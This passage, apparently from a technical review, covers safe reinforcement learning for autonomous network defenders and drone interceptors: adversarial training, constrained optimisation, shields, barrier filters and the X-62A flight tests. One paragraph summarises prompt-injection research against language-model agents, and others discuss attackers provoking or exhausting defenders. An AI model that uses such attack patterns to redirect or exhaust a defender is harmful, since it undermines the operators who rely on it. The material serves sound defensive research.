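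The remedy is to keep training against old opponents. A program that trains against an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors can't gain by favouring any of the three. If both players choose each move a third of the time, neither can do better by changing alone, so they are at a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability measures the distance from this equilibrium as the most that a player could gain by switching to the best reply. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always chooses rock loses 1 point per game to an opponent who always chooses paper. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each loses an average of 0.25 points per game to the same opponent, because paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. A player who chooses all three equally loses nothing on average against any opponent.

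For a network, nobody can write down all the strategies, so researchers build up a collection. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe the usual method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Simulate every attacker in the collection against every defender and record the average scores.
2. Calculate the equilibrium for these scores, which gives each attacker and each defender a probability of being used.
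3. Train a new attacker against that mixture of defenders, and a new defender against that mixture of attackers.
4. Add both to the collection and repeat until neither newcomer does better than the existing mixture.

Simulation time rises quickly as agents are added, because ten attackers and ten defenders make 100 pairs and twenty of each make 400. At three milliseconds a step, CybORG takes five minutes to run 1,000 games of 100 steps. Running that many games for each pair would take about eight hours for 100 pairs and 33 for 400, not counting training or the agents' own computation. Lanier and colleagues reduce this time by simulating only the pairs most likely to affect the equilibrium and using a neural network to predict the other scores. On two cyber-defence simulators, their method produced less exploitable mixtures than the alternatives when simulation was most limited.

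### Does it work against new attackers?

The best direct evidence for network defence comes from BAE Systems' work for the ARCD programme. In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this method that can use several learning algorithms to produce the new policies. They report that the repeated training takes a lot of computation, and they use potential-based reward shaping to speed it up. In *AI vs. AI*, Miles reports that the resulting mixture of defenders was much harder to exploit. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE 2 and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 in PrimAITE.

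These figures are encouraging because they come from attackers trained to beat the finished mixture. But true exploitability can't be negative, since an attacker can always keep its current strategy and gain zero. The −12.50 in CAGE 2 means that the new attacker, trained with PPO, did worse than the attackers already in the collection. A better search might have found a weakness, since Trident did far more damage than PPO in CAGE 4. Masukawa and colleagues suggest using attackers like theirs to train stronger defenders, but they have not yet done so.

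Research on language models gives some further support for training against attackers that learn. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that models trained this way became the most robust on tests kept out of training. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants to take over a model. *CoDeL* (2026), which examined similar attacks on language-model agents, helps explain the advantage. When the attacks stayed fixed, their success rate fell from 40% to under 5% within three rounds, after which there was little left to learn. An evolving attacker kept finding new weaknesses for ten rounds. However, a language model can usually ignore a planted instruction without harm, while a network defender that ignores an alert may be letting an intruder through.

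A larger collection of training opponents can also leave out simple behavior. The pursuer that trained only against fleeing drones often failed to catch a hovering one, so a defender's training should include weak and inactive opponents as well as strong ones.

The contest between attacker and defender does not necessarily reach a stable outcome. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight generations. The advantage shifted between attackers and defenders, some failures persisted, and by the fifth and sixth generations attackers had begun to target the new defence itself. The experiment ran only once for each robot, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

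### Provoking the defender

A network defender can cut off machines and block traffic, and an attacker could try to make it do this to healthy parts of the network. The attacker would only need to make healthy machines look infected, without taking them over. The longer FARLAND paper lists getting the defender to take specific actions as a possible aim of a deceptive attacker, and *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that misleading inputs can provoke unintended defensive actions.

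By the ratings that Nyberg and colleagues used, an attacker who tricked the defender into switching off a healthy office computer would do about 70% as much harm as by capturing it.

The closest thing to an experimental example is an accident in Meijer's project. In early training runs, the attacker and the defender often got stuck in a loop in which the attacker took over a machine, the defender restored it, and the attacker took it over again. Meijer compared this to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to its users. She wanted the attacker to go on to the operational server, so she changed its reward to discourage the loop. The final attacker still forced the defender to use Restore more often, but Meijer doesn't report how much more. In the loop, the defender was overusing a reasonable response to machines that really were compromised, rather than being fooled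 into restoring healthy ones.

Nobody appears to have measured how much disruption an attacker can cause by provoking a learned defender into isolating healthy machines. The results from ADS-24 suggest that it could be considerable, because ordinary false alarms led one agent to do far more harm than the attacker did. An attacker who set off such alarms on purpose might do worse. Researchers could test this by rewarding an attacker for each healthy machine the defender isolates, then comparing the number isolated with the numbers under an ordinary attacker and under no attacker. They would also have to check that a defender trained to resist provocation still responds to real intrusions, since an attacker could benefit just as much from a defender that has learned to ignore alarms.

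## How can limits be built into training?

Most of the agents described so far were trained with rewards that penalize harmful side effects. CybORG deducts a point for each Restore, for example, and the outdoor interceptor lost reward as it approached a stall. To set a penalty, designers must decide how much harm a given success justifies. They can instead set a separate limit, such as ten minutes of downtime a day, and let the training algorithm calculate how heavily to weigh the harm. A hospital may well know how long its records can be offline, but not how many infected laptops would justify another minute of downtime.

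### A penalty and a limit compared

Suppose a team has two policies for defending a network, and each gives the same result in every episode:

| Policy | Compromised host-steps | Downtime |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 5 |

A compromised host-step is one host under the attacker's control for one step, and a unit of downtime is one host offline for one step. The organisation allows 10 units of downtime.

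If the reward deducts 1 point per compromised host-step and λ points per unit of downtime, A scores −1 − 20λ and B scores −6 − 5λ. The scores are equal when λ is 1/3. If λ is smaller, A scores better but breaks the limit, and if λ is larger, B scores better but uses only half the allowance.

A mixture of the two can use the whole allowance. If the team runs A in a fraction p of episodes and B in the rest, the average downtime is 20p + 5(1 − p), which equals 10 when p is 1/3. The average number of compromised host-steps is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 6 = 4.33, compared with 6 for B alone.

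The mathematical model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP). It adds to the ordinary model a cost for each action in each state, and a limit d. The agent's task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is again the average return and J_C is the average total cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Mixtures are common solutions. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) analyses a controller that decides when to add another copy of a service, and proves that the best strategy can be a random mixture of two fixed ones.

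Many definitions discount later costs the same way as later rewards, which can weaken a limit. At a discount factor of 0.99, a Restore at step 300 counts as only 0.05 of a Restore, so a defender could use far more than 50 Restores while its discounted total stayed below 50. Designers who want to limit the actual total have to leave the costs undiscounted.

### The Lagrangian method

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes the Lagrangian method as the dominant approach to safe learning without a model of the environment. It turns the penalty λ into a number that changes during training, called the multiplier. The algorithm maximises

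J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and adjusts λ according to how well the policy is keeping to the limit. With PPO, each round has four steps:

1. The current policy plays a batch of episodes, and the simulator records rewards and costs separately.
2. The algorithm estimates each action's advantage as usual, and does the same for cost.
3. PPO updates the policy, using the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage.
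4. The algorithm changes λ to max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)), where η is a small step size.

The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls towards zero while there is allowance to spare. In the example, suppose that λ starts at 0, η is 0.01, and training finds the better-scoring policy in every round:

| Round | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Policy used | Downtime minus limit |
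|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −6 | A | +10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −3 | −6.5 | A | +10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | −5 | −7 | A | +10 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −7 | −7.5 | A | +10 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −9 | −8 | B | −5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | −8 | −7.75 | B | −5 |
| 7 | 0.30 | −7 | −7.5 | A | +10 |

From round 4 onwards the sequence A, B, B repeats, so training uses A exactly a third of the time, which is the best mixture. But a team that stops after any round is left with A or B alone. Neural networks change more gradually, but their costs can also swing above and below the limit. A variant called PID Lagrangian damps the swings by also accounting for how long the excess has lasted and how fast it is changing.

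### Constrained policy optimisation and current benchmarks

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is meant to keep every update within the limit, whereas the Lagrangian method corrects a policy after it has broken the limit. Before each update, CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect both reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward, considering only changes that keep the predicted cost within the limit and are small enough for the estimates to be reliable. If the policy is already over the limit, CPO ignores reward and reduces the cost first.

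In theory, this bounds how far any update can exceed the limit. In practice, the estimates come from a limited number of episodes and an approximate calculation. *SteinGate* (2026) tested CPO on four simulated robot tasks and found that its cost often stayed close to or above the limit during training. CPO also needs more calculation per update than PPO. *CSPO* (2026) classes it as a second-order method, meaning one that accounts for how the effect of a change varies with its size, and lists newer, first-order methods that avoid the extra calculation.

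Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO, but did not include CPO. They trained each method ten times for 500 million steps in each of 24 settings (eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty). The tasks included reaching a goal without entering hazardous areas, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode.

| Method | How it treats the cost | Settings within the limit | Settings with the highest reward within the limit |
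|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update, with simpler calculations than CPO | 83% | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | Multiplier with damping | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the policy breaks the limit | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | Improves reward when within the limit, reduces cost otherwise | 58% | 3 |
| Penalty in the reward | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 50% | 1 |
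| Sauté | Shows the agent its remaining allowance | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores the cost | 12% | 2 |

P3O and FOCOPS most often achieved the highest reward within the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian stayed within it most reliably but usually earned less reward. The fixed penalty kept to the limit in 88% of the easiest tasks but only 25% of the hardest, where the same penalty weight no longer produced the same behaviour.

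Other benchmarks rank the methods differently. In *SteinGate*, PPO-Lagrangian stayed above the limit for long periods. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which tested stricter limits, found that PPO-Lagrangian often had poor reward, poor safety or both, and that FOCOPS was generally less safe than its rivals. No method in that comparison was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks. Rankings also depend on settings. Tomilin and colleagues raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on one task from about 30 to 81, ahead of FOCOPS, just by reducing PPO's clipping range. The method that wins a robot benchmark may therefore not be the best one for a network defender or an interceptor.

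### Limits on bad episodes

The mixture of A and B keeps to the limit on average, but a third of its episodes have a downtime of 20, double the allowance. This may be acceptable if the organisation pays for downtime by the hour. It is not acceptable if a ward can manage without its records for ten minutes but not for twenty. Average limits are even less suitable for interceptors when the limit is on collisions with uninvolved aircraft, because a limit of 0.001 collisions per flight still permits an average of one collision per thousand flights.

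A stricter limit applies to the conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst episodes. For example, the average downtime of the worst 10% of episodes might be capped at 10. If the team uses A in a fraction q of episodes, with q below 0.1, this average is 5 + 150q, so q can be at most 1/30. The strictest version applies the limit to every episode, which rules out A altogether.

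| The downtime limit of 10 applies to | Share of episodes using A | Average compromised host-steps | Episodes over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all episodes | 1/3 | 4.33 | 33% |
| The average of the worst 10% | 1/30 | 5.83 | 3.3% |
| Every episode | 0 | 6 | 0% |

The worst-case limit makes bad episodes rare or mild but doesn't rule them out. In this example it gives up almost as much protection as the strictest limit, because A's downtime is far above the allowance. With less extreme policies to choose from, the loss of protection could be much smaller.

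Training on the worst cases is also slower, since most episodes contribute little to the estimate. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) addresses this by learning the distribution of costs as well as their average, so the algorithm can calculate the average of the worst cases directly. The network then has to make accurate predictions about events that are rare in its training data.

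Designers can enforce a limit on every episode by including the remaining allowance in what the agent observes, as Sauté does. A defender can then use Restore freely at first and more carefully as the allowance runs out. *A Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reliable Wireless Autonomy* (2026) describes stricter methods that apply a limit, or a separate multiplier, in each state. Such limits can be impossible to meet. For example, the defender cannot keep downtime at zero if an intruder has already shut down a server.

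A neural network trained with these methods may still break the limit. Sauté's low score in CRAX shows how far a method can fall short of its aim. Testing can't rule out violations completely, since 600 episodes without one would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.5%.

### Limits for network defenders

The most direct test in network defence is Silva's *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*. Silva set three limits for each CAGE 4 episode: 50 Restores, 10 Restores with no visible alert, and 20 firewall changes. These numbers were chosen for the test, and a real organisation would have to set its own. For the main comparison, Silva trained graph-based PPO defenders with and without a Lagrangian multiplier for each limit, in three runs of 200 episodes. A more elaborate version added a memory, the remaining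 allowances as inputs, and extra weight on the worst episodes.

| Defender | Average return | Average Restores | Episodes with more than 50 Restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
| Reward only | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| With limits | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| With limits, elaborate version | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

CAGE 4 already deducts a point for each Restore, but that penalty was small next to the thousands of points the reward-only defenders lost in other ways. The limits cut Restores by 96%, and only two of the 600 episodes had more than 50. They also removed the benefit of having a defender, since doing nothing scored 200 points more. Doing nothing meets all three limits, yet training failed to find a policy as good.

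The firewall limit may have contributed to the low scores. Both blocking and reopening a zone count toward the limit, so a defender that had used up its changes might be unable to reconnect the staff it had cut off. Silva did not test this explanation.

The low violation rate is also weak evidence for the Lagrangian method, because Silva combined it with a rule that blocks Restores once the defenders have used all 50. If the block keeps the total close to 50, the multiplier has almost no excess to respond to. But the five defenders act at the same time, so several can use the last permitted Restore together. This may explain why the elaborate version averaged fewer than 50 Restores but still exceeded the limit in about one episode in seven.

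These defenders had very little training, which makes the lost performance hard to interpret. KEEP trained for ten times as many episodes and averaged −458. The winner of CAGE 4 lost only 114 points on average, so it can't have averaged more than 114 Restores. Good defence evidently doesn't require 355, and a better-trained defender might meet the limit while losing much less performance.

Silva also tried risk-sensitive training without any limits, updating the policy using only the worst tenth of episodes in each batch. After 100 episodes, the average return in the worst 10% was −6,509, compared with −6,226 for a similar defender that trained for 200 episodes and learned from all of them. Severe, network-wide alerts occurred in 9% of the risk-sensitive defender's episodes and 1.5% of the other defender's. The comparison is rough because each defender had only one run and their training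 lengths differed, but the results are consistent with the idea that discarding nine tenths of the experience slows learning.

Constrained methods are easier to analyse when the defender has fewer choices. *CSLE* (2026) describes a controller that decides only whether to add another copy of a service. It must keep down the cost of running the copies while the service stays available for a required share of the time. A requirement of 99.9% would allow about 8.8 hours of disruption a year. Because this requirement is an average, the controller could meet it even with one outage lasting a whole working day.

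### Limits for interceptors

Drone researchers still mostly handle safety through the reward. *AgilePE* (2026), for example, trains pursuers and evaders with three safety penalties, including one that grows exponentially once an aircraft exceeds its speed limit. No study of learned drone interception appears to have both trained with a safety limit separate from the reward and reported how often the aircraft broke it. The closest figures are counts of crashes and departures from the permitted area in some flight and simulation tests.

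An opponent can also use the agent's caution against it. Gavin and colleagues warn that an evader can quickly learn to stay close to the arena walls, where the pursuer risks a penalty if it follows. A separate limit would not remove this problem. If an interceptor must never enter the airspace above a school, a hostile drone is safest there. An attacker who knows that a network defender has only 50 Restores could provoke it into using them early, then start the real attack.

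### Removing actions in advance

Before the agent chooses, action masking removes actions that are never acceptable or can't work in the current situation. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 50% to isolating a server, 30% to analysing it and 20% to waiting. If the rules forbid isolating that server, the mask sets the first probability to zero and scales up the others in proportion, to 60% and 40%. The policy can't choose the forbidden action even at the start of training, when its choices are close to random.

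An agent trained with a penalty has to try an action, perhaps many times, before it learns to avoid it. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking invalid actions in network defence because trying them wastes training time and may have undefined effects in the simulator. They cite a suggestion from Molina-Markham's group that designers write down the conditions each action requires and derive the mask from these. KEEP's check that it isn't busy works similarly. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* goes further, with a method that learns which actions to permit, using a graph of causes and effects in an investigation.

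An agent trained with a mask doesn't learn that the masked action is bad. PPO adjusts only the probabilities of actions the agent was allowed to choose, so it doesn't correct any tendency the network has to isolate the server. If a software update later removes the mask, the defender may isolate the server at the first opportunity. The same mask therefore has to be used in both training and deployment.

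An action mask can enforce only rules that the defender has enough information to check. For example, it can forbid isolating the payroll server, which the defender can identify, but not isolating healthy machines, because the defender can't tell which ones are healthy. In training, a mask could use the simulator's record of which machines are healthy, but that record wouldn't exist on a real network, so the mask couldn't enforce the rule there.

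### When the simulator underestimates the harm

A limit learned in simulation applies only to simulated harm, so a defender can exceed it in deployment. Suppose a defender may cause 50 minutes of downtime a day, and the simulator assumes that a Restore takes five minutes. The defender learns to use ten Restores a day. If a Restore really takes 12 minutes, the same behaviour causes 120 minutes of downtime. The defender may also act more often than it did in training if false alarms trigger its actions, as they did in ADS-24.

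As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, express the problem as a bound:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × mismatch

The mismatch is the average distance between the simulator's next state and the real one, over the situations the policy encounters. L measures how much a small change in state can alter the future cost. At a discount factor of 0.99, γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a small error at each step can allow a large excess.

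Domain randomisation doesn't guarantee that a policy will stay within a limit in reality, because it usually applies the limit to the average over all the simulated versions. A policy that causes a downtime of 2 in one version and 18 in another averages 10, so it meets a limit of 10. If reality resembles the second version, the policy will break the limit every day.

SPiDR therefore adds an extra cost wherever differently randomised simulators predict different outcomes. The policy learns to avoid those situations or to leave a larger margin. As and colleagues tested it on two kinds of real robot, and it met the limits without any training on the robots themselves. However, a policy may avoid situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. The method also can't detect an error that all the simulators share. If none of them includes false alarms, they will all predict that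 the defender causes little disruption.

Data from the real system can reduce the mismatch. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) derives a similar bound for a policy that uses real data to estimate which version of the simulator it is in. As that estimate improves, the policy can exceed the limit by less.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, leave the simulator as it is and test each new policy before deployment. Their method, Dejavu, needs an older policy already operating safely on the real system. It reuses the older policy's records, giving more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce. If the old policy isolated a suspicious laptop 10% of the time and the new one would do so 20% of the time, an episode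 with that isolation counts double, other things being equal. Dejavu uses these weighted costs to calculate an upper bound on the new policy's average cost, and approves the policy only if the bound is within the limit.

Every test carries some risk of approving an unsafe policy, and an organisation that keeps updating its defender will run many tests. Dejavu divides a fixed total risk among them. In the simplest version, with a total of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The sum never exceeds 5%, however many tests follow. A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it may increase the amount of real data needed to approve a policy. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate training simulators.

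The method would be harder to use for network defence. The weights multiply from step to step, so if the new policy is just 1% more likely than the old one to choose each recorded action, a 500-step episode gets a weight of about 145. The new policy must therefore stay close to the old one. Dejavu caps the weights to keep the calculation manageable, but when the cap applies, the bound may be too low.

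The organisation also has to measure the harm being limited on the real system. It can measure downtime, but it cannot reliably measure undetected intrusions. The records also show only how attackers behaved against the old defender. If attackers change their tactics in response to the new one, it may exceed the limit in real use even though it stayed within it in the test.

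## How can limits be enforced while the agent runs?

A policy trained with limits may still break them, so engineers can add a separate component that checks each action before it takes effect. This checker permits the action, corrects it or hands control to a simpler program. Engineers don't need to trust or understand the neural network as long as they can trust the checker, which can be small enough to examine thoroughly.

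### A vehicle approaching a boundary

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a boundary it must not cross, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

A checker that waits until the vehicle reaches the boundary therefore acts 40 metres too late. It has to preserve the vehicle's ability to stop, which it can do by tracking the spare distance

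h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the boundary. At 50 metres the spare distance is 10 metres, so the vehicle can still stop in time.

If 0.6 seconds pass between the order to brake and the brakes taking hold, the vehicle covers 12 metres in that time and needs 52 metres in total to stop. If the checker orders full braking 50 metres from the boundary, the vehicle crosses it at about 4.5 m/s and stops 2 metres beyond it. With weaker brakes that manage only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 50 metres even without a delay. The checker's guarantee therefore depends on how accurately it models the vehicle and its timing.

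### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield from a rule and a simplified model of the environment. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds". The computer then treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment:

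1. It marks every state that breaks the rule as unsafe.
2. It also marks states where the environment can force a move into an unsafe state, and states where every action by the agent leads to one.
3. It repeats the previous step until it finds no more unsafe states.
4. In each remaining state, the shield permits only actions that avoid the unsafe ones.

In the vehicle example, this process works backwards from the boundary. At 20 m/s, it marks every position less than 40 metres from the boundary as unsafe, because the vehicle cannot brake in time to avoid crossing it.

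Engineers can place the shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions much like the action masks used in training, or after the agent, where it replaces only unsafe actions. The model of the environment can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow for everything relevant that the real environment might do.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents with and without shields in small grid worlds. In one, where agents could slip into lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely slipped. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping. In another, an adversary tried to catch the agent. The shield guarded against the adversary's worst possible moves, so the agent could concentrate on reaching its goal.

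### Corrections and backup controllers

Blocking actions works well when an agent chooses from a list of commands, but a vehicle can brake by any amount. A control barrier function lets the checker make the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. It uses a quantity such as h, which is positive or zero in safe states, and limits how quickly that quantity may fall:

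rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The number α controls how cautious the filter is. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so the system can't leave the safe region. At every moment, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find, among the commands that satisfy this condition, the one closest to the policy's choice.

For the vehicle, with α set to 1 per second, the condition becomes

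braking ≥ 5 × (1 − h/v)

At 50 metres, this requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². The filter would raise a policy output of 1 m/s² to 2.5 m/s², but it wouldn't change an output of 3 m/s².

Distance alone wouldn't work as h in this condition, because braking changes the vehicle's speed immediately but its distance only later. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers ways to handle such indirect effects, as well as limits on what brakes and motors can do.

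Run-time assurance with a backup controller lets the policy act until the last safe moment. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a monitor predicts the state the policy's action would lead to, then simulates the backup from that state. The policy stays in control if the backup could still keep the system safe; otherwise, the backup takes over. The backup can be crude, since it only has to be safe. For the vehicle, it could apply full braking.

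The table shows how the two methods respond if the policy wants to hold its speed at 20 m/s.

| Distance to the boundary | Spare distance | Barrier filter | Backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | Makes no correction | Leaves the policy in control |
| 50 m | 10 m | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² | Leaves the policy in control |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Takes over and brakes at 5 m/s² |

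A fixed-wing interceptor can't stop in the air, so its backup must be a manoeuvre it can continue safely, such as circling inside the permitted area, and the monitor has to leave enough room for the turn. Avoiding other aircraft is harder because the monitor needs data on where they are and how they might move. A monitor that relied on the same camera as the policy could make the same mistakes. In the outdoor tests described earlier, it might also have mistaken the bird or uninvolved aircraft for the target.

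### Allowing for a wrong model

Engineers can protect against errors by designing for the worst case. If they aren't sure the brakes will deliver 5 m/s², they can design for 4, but the vehicle must then start braking 10 metres earlier. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory of barrier functions to cover errors in the equations of motion.

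*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields that loosen their restrictions as they collect measurements. Suppose engineers know only that the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s². The shield first reserves 67 metres for stopping. If measurements then indicate that the brakes deliver at least 4.5 m/s², it can reduce this to 44 metres. Measurements can be wrong, so each update uses up part of a safety budget that limits the total risk. Once the budget is gone, the shield can't update again.

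In some models, chance events mean that no action is completely safe. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees for this case, during training and afterwards, but the designers must already know the probabilities of the events that affect safety. Those might be available for a machine that fails at a known rate, but nobody has reliable probabilities for an intruder's next move.

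### Do agents come to depend on the checker?

Like an action mask, a checker that runs during training hides the consequences of bad actions from the agent. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to test whether this made them depend on the checker. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some trained with PPO and others with SAC, an algorithm that reuses older experience. The checkers included several backup controllers and filters that make the smallest correction needed. The researchers repeated each set-up with ten random starts and tested each finished agent 100 times, with the checker on and off.

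The table gives success rates for PPO agents trained with one type of backup controller. Some agents lost a small amount of reward whenever the backup took over.

| Task | Penalty for using the backup | Success with backup on | Success with backup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
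| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the system that enforces their limits. Whether this happened varied with the random seed, even among agents trained in the same way. Dependence was less likely when training penalized agents for needing the system to intervene.

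The most effective method overall was to train without a checker and penalise safety violations directly. That suits training in simulation, where a crash causes no damage. If training has to be safe, the researchers recommend a checker with a penalty for using it. Backup controllers that used a safe region computed in advance gave the most consistent results. Filters that made small corrections restricted exploration more, so the agents gathered less varied experience. All three tasks were simple and let the agent see the full state, so the dependence rates may not apply to network defence or interception.

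*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a related effect in agents that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the checker and its penalty cut a simulated quadcopter's average interval between commands from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and made its flight less stable. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

A policy's dependence on the checker does little harm while the checker works, but the policy is likely to do badly when the checker fails. Engineers who count the two as separate layers of protection may therefore overestimate the system's safety.

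### Rules for network defenders

The simplest network rule forbids the defender from automatically isolating certain critical servers. Before each command runs, the checker compares the command's target with a list of these servers and discards any command to isolate one of them. Engineers can easily verify the checker, but the list may be wrong. If the payroll system moves to a new machine and nobody updates the list, the checker protects the old machine and lets the defender isolate the new one.

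The rule also has to cover every action with the same effect as the one it forbids. A defender that isn't allowed to isolate the payroll server might instead restore it or block traffic to its subnet, and either could stop people from using it.

Even a complete rule with a correct list fails if the intruder is on a protected server, because the defender can't isolate that server. An attacker who knows the rule therefore has a good reason to go there first. In that case the defender needs a less disruptive response, such as closing a single connection or alerting a person.

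Timing is a problem here, as it was for the vehicle that travelled 12 metres before its brakes took hold. Several of Silva's CAGE 4 defenders could use the last permitted Restore at the same time and so exceed the limit.

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, computed a full shield for a small network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Their rule requires that at least three hosts keep running and that the database and the backup server are never both compromised or destroyed at the same time. In the main version, the attacker can try to destroy hosts at most twice.

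The shield has to account for what could happen after an action, as it does for the vehicle. Suppose the defender has already isolated one host, and the attacker controls another that is still running. Isolating a third host would leave three running, which satisfies the rule. But the attacker could then destroy the host it controls and leave only two, so the shield forbids the isolation.

The model has 150,000 states, and the rule is already broken in 100,000 of them. Working backwards from those, the computer found another 26,270 from which the attacker could force a violation, which left 23,730 safe states. The starting state is safe, so a defender using the shield can always keep the rule if the model is correct. On average, the shield left about 72% of the defender's actions available.

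Hsain and Almuhammadi also tried four variations of the network, the rule and the attacker. The defender could keep the rule in all of them, even when the attacker had no limit on destroying hosts. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other within these limits:

| Network | Average share of hosts that were clean |
|---|---|
| Original | 53.9% |
| Extra connections between hosts | 22.7% |
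| Forgotten remote-access link removed | 80.7% |

In the network with extra connections, the defender never broke the rule, yet only about one host in five was clean on average. A shield guarantees only that its rule is followed, so the network can still be in poor condition. Removing one forgotten link improved the results far more than one would expect from the safety guarantee alone.

This shield would be hard to use on a real network because it depends on the defender always knowing the true state of every host. The number of states also grows fivefold with each added host. With the same rule and attacker limits, ten hosts would give about 470 million states, and the 13 hosts of CAGE 2 would give about 59 billion. A usable shield for a larger network would need a much simpler model or a narrower rule.

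*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* tests a checker that learns from past episodes to predict whether an action is likely to push the defender over one of its limits later. The checker screens actions before they run and does not need a complete model of the network. Its predictions can be wrong, so Silva reports measured violation rates and claims no formal guarantee.

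### Flight tests on the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme put machine-learning agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA (2023) reported that the early flights, which used simulated opponents, had no major problems but showed some differences from the simulator's results.

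Safety pilots on board could independently disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the aircraft also had fail-safes and, according to DARPA, never violated human norms for safe flight.

This is encouraging evidence that a learned policy can fly safely within a larger system of protections. It is weaker evidence that the policy itself is safe, because automatic fail-safes may have corrected its mistakes before the pilots needed to intervene. To judge the policy separately, outsiders would need to know how often the fail-safes acted and what the policy had proposed each time. With only 21 flights, the true rate of pilot takeovers could also be as high as about 13%, even if none had occurred.

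Officials also didn't disclose who won the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, told reporters that the question didn't necessarily capture the nuance of the tests. Without the results, outsiders can't tell how much the safety limits reduced performance.

Newer flights have used live sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights. An AI agent tracked the jet with an infrared sensor and steered the X-62A into position. The company doesn't give the number of failed attempts. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that a safety pilot is aboard every test flight.

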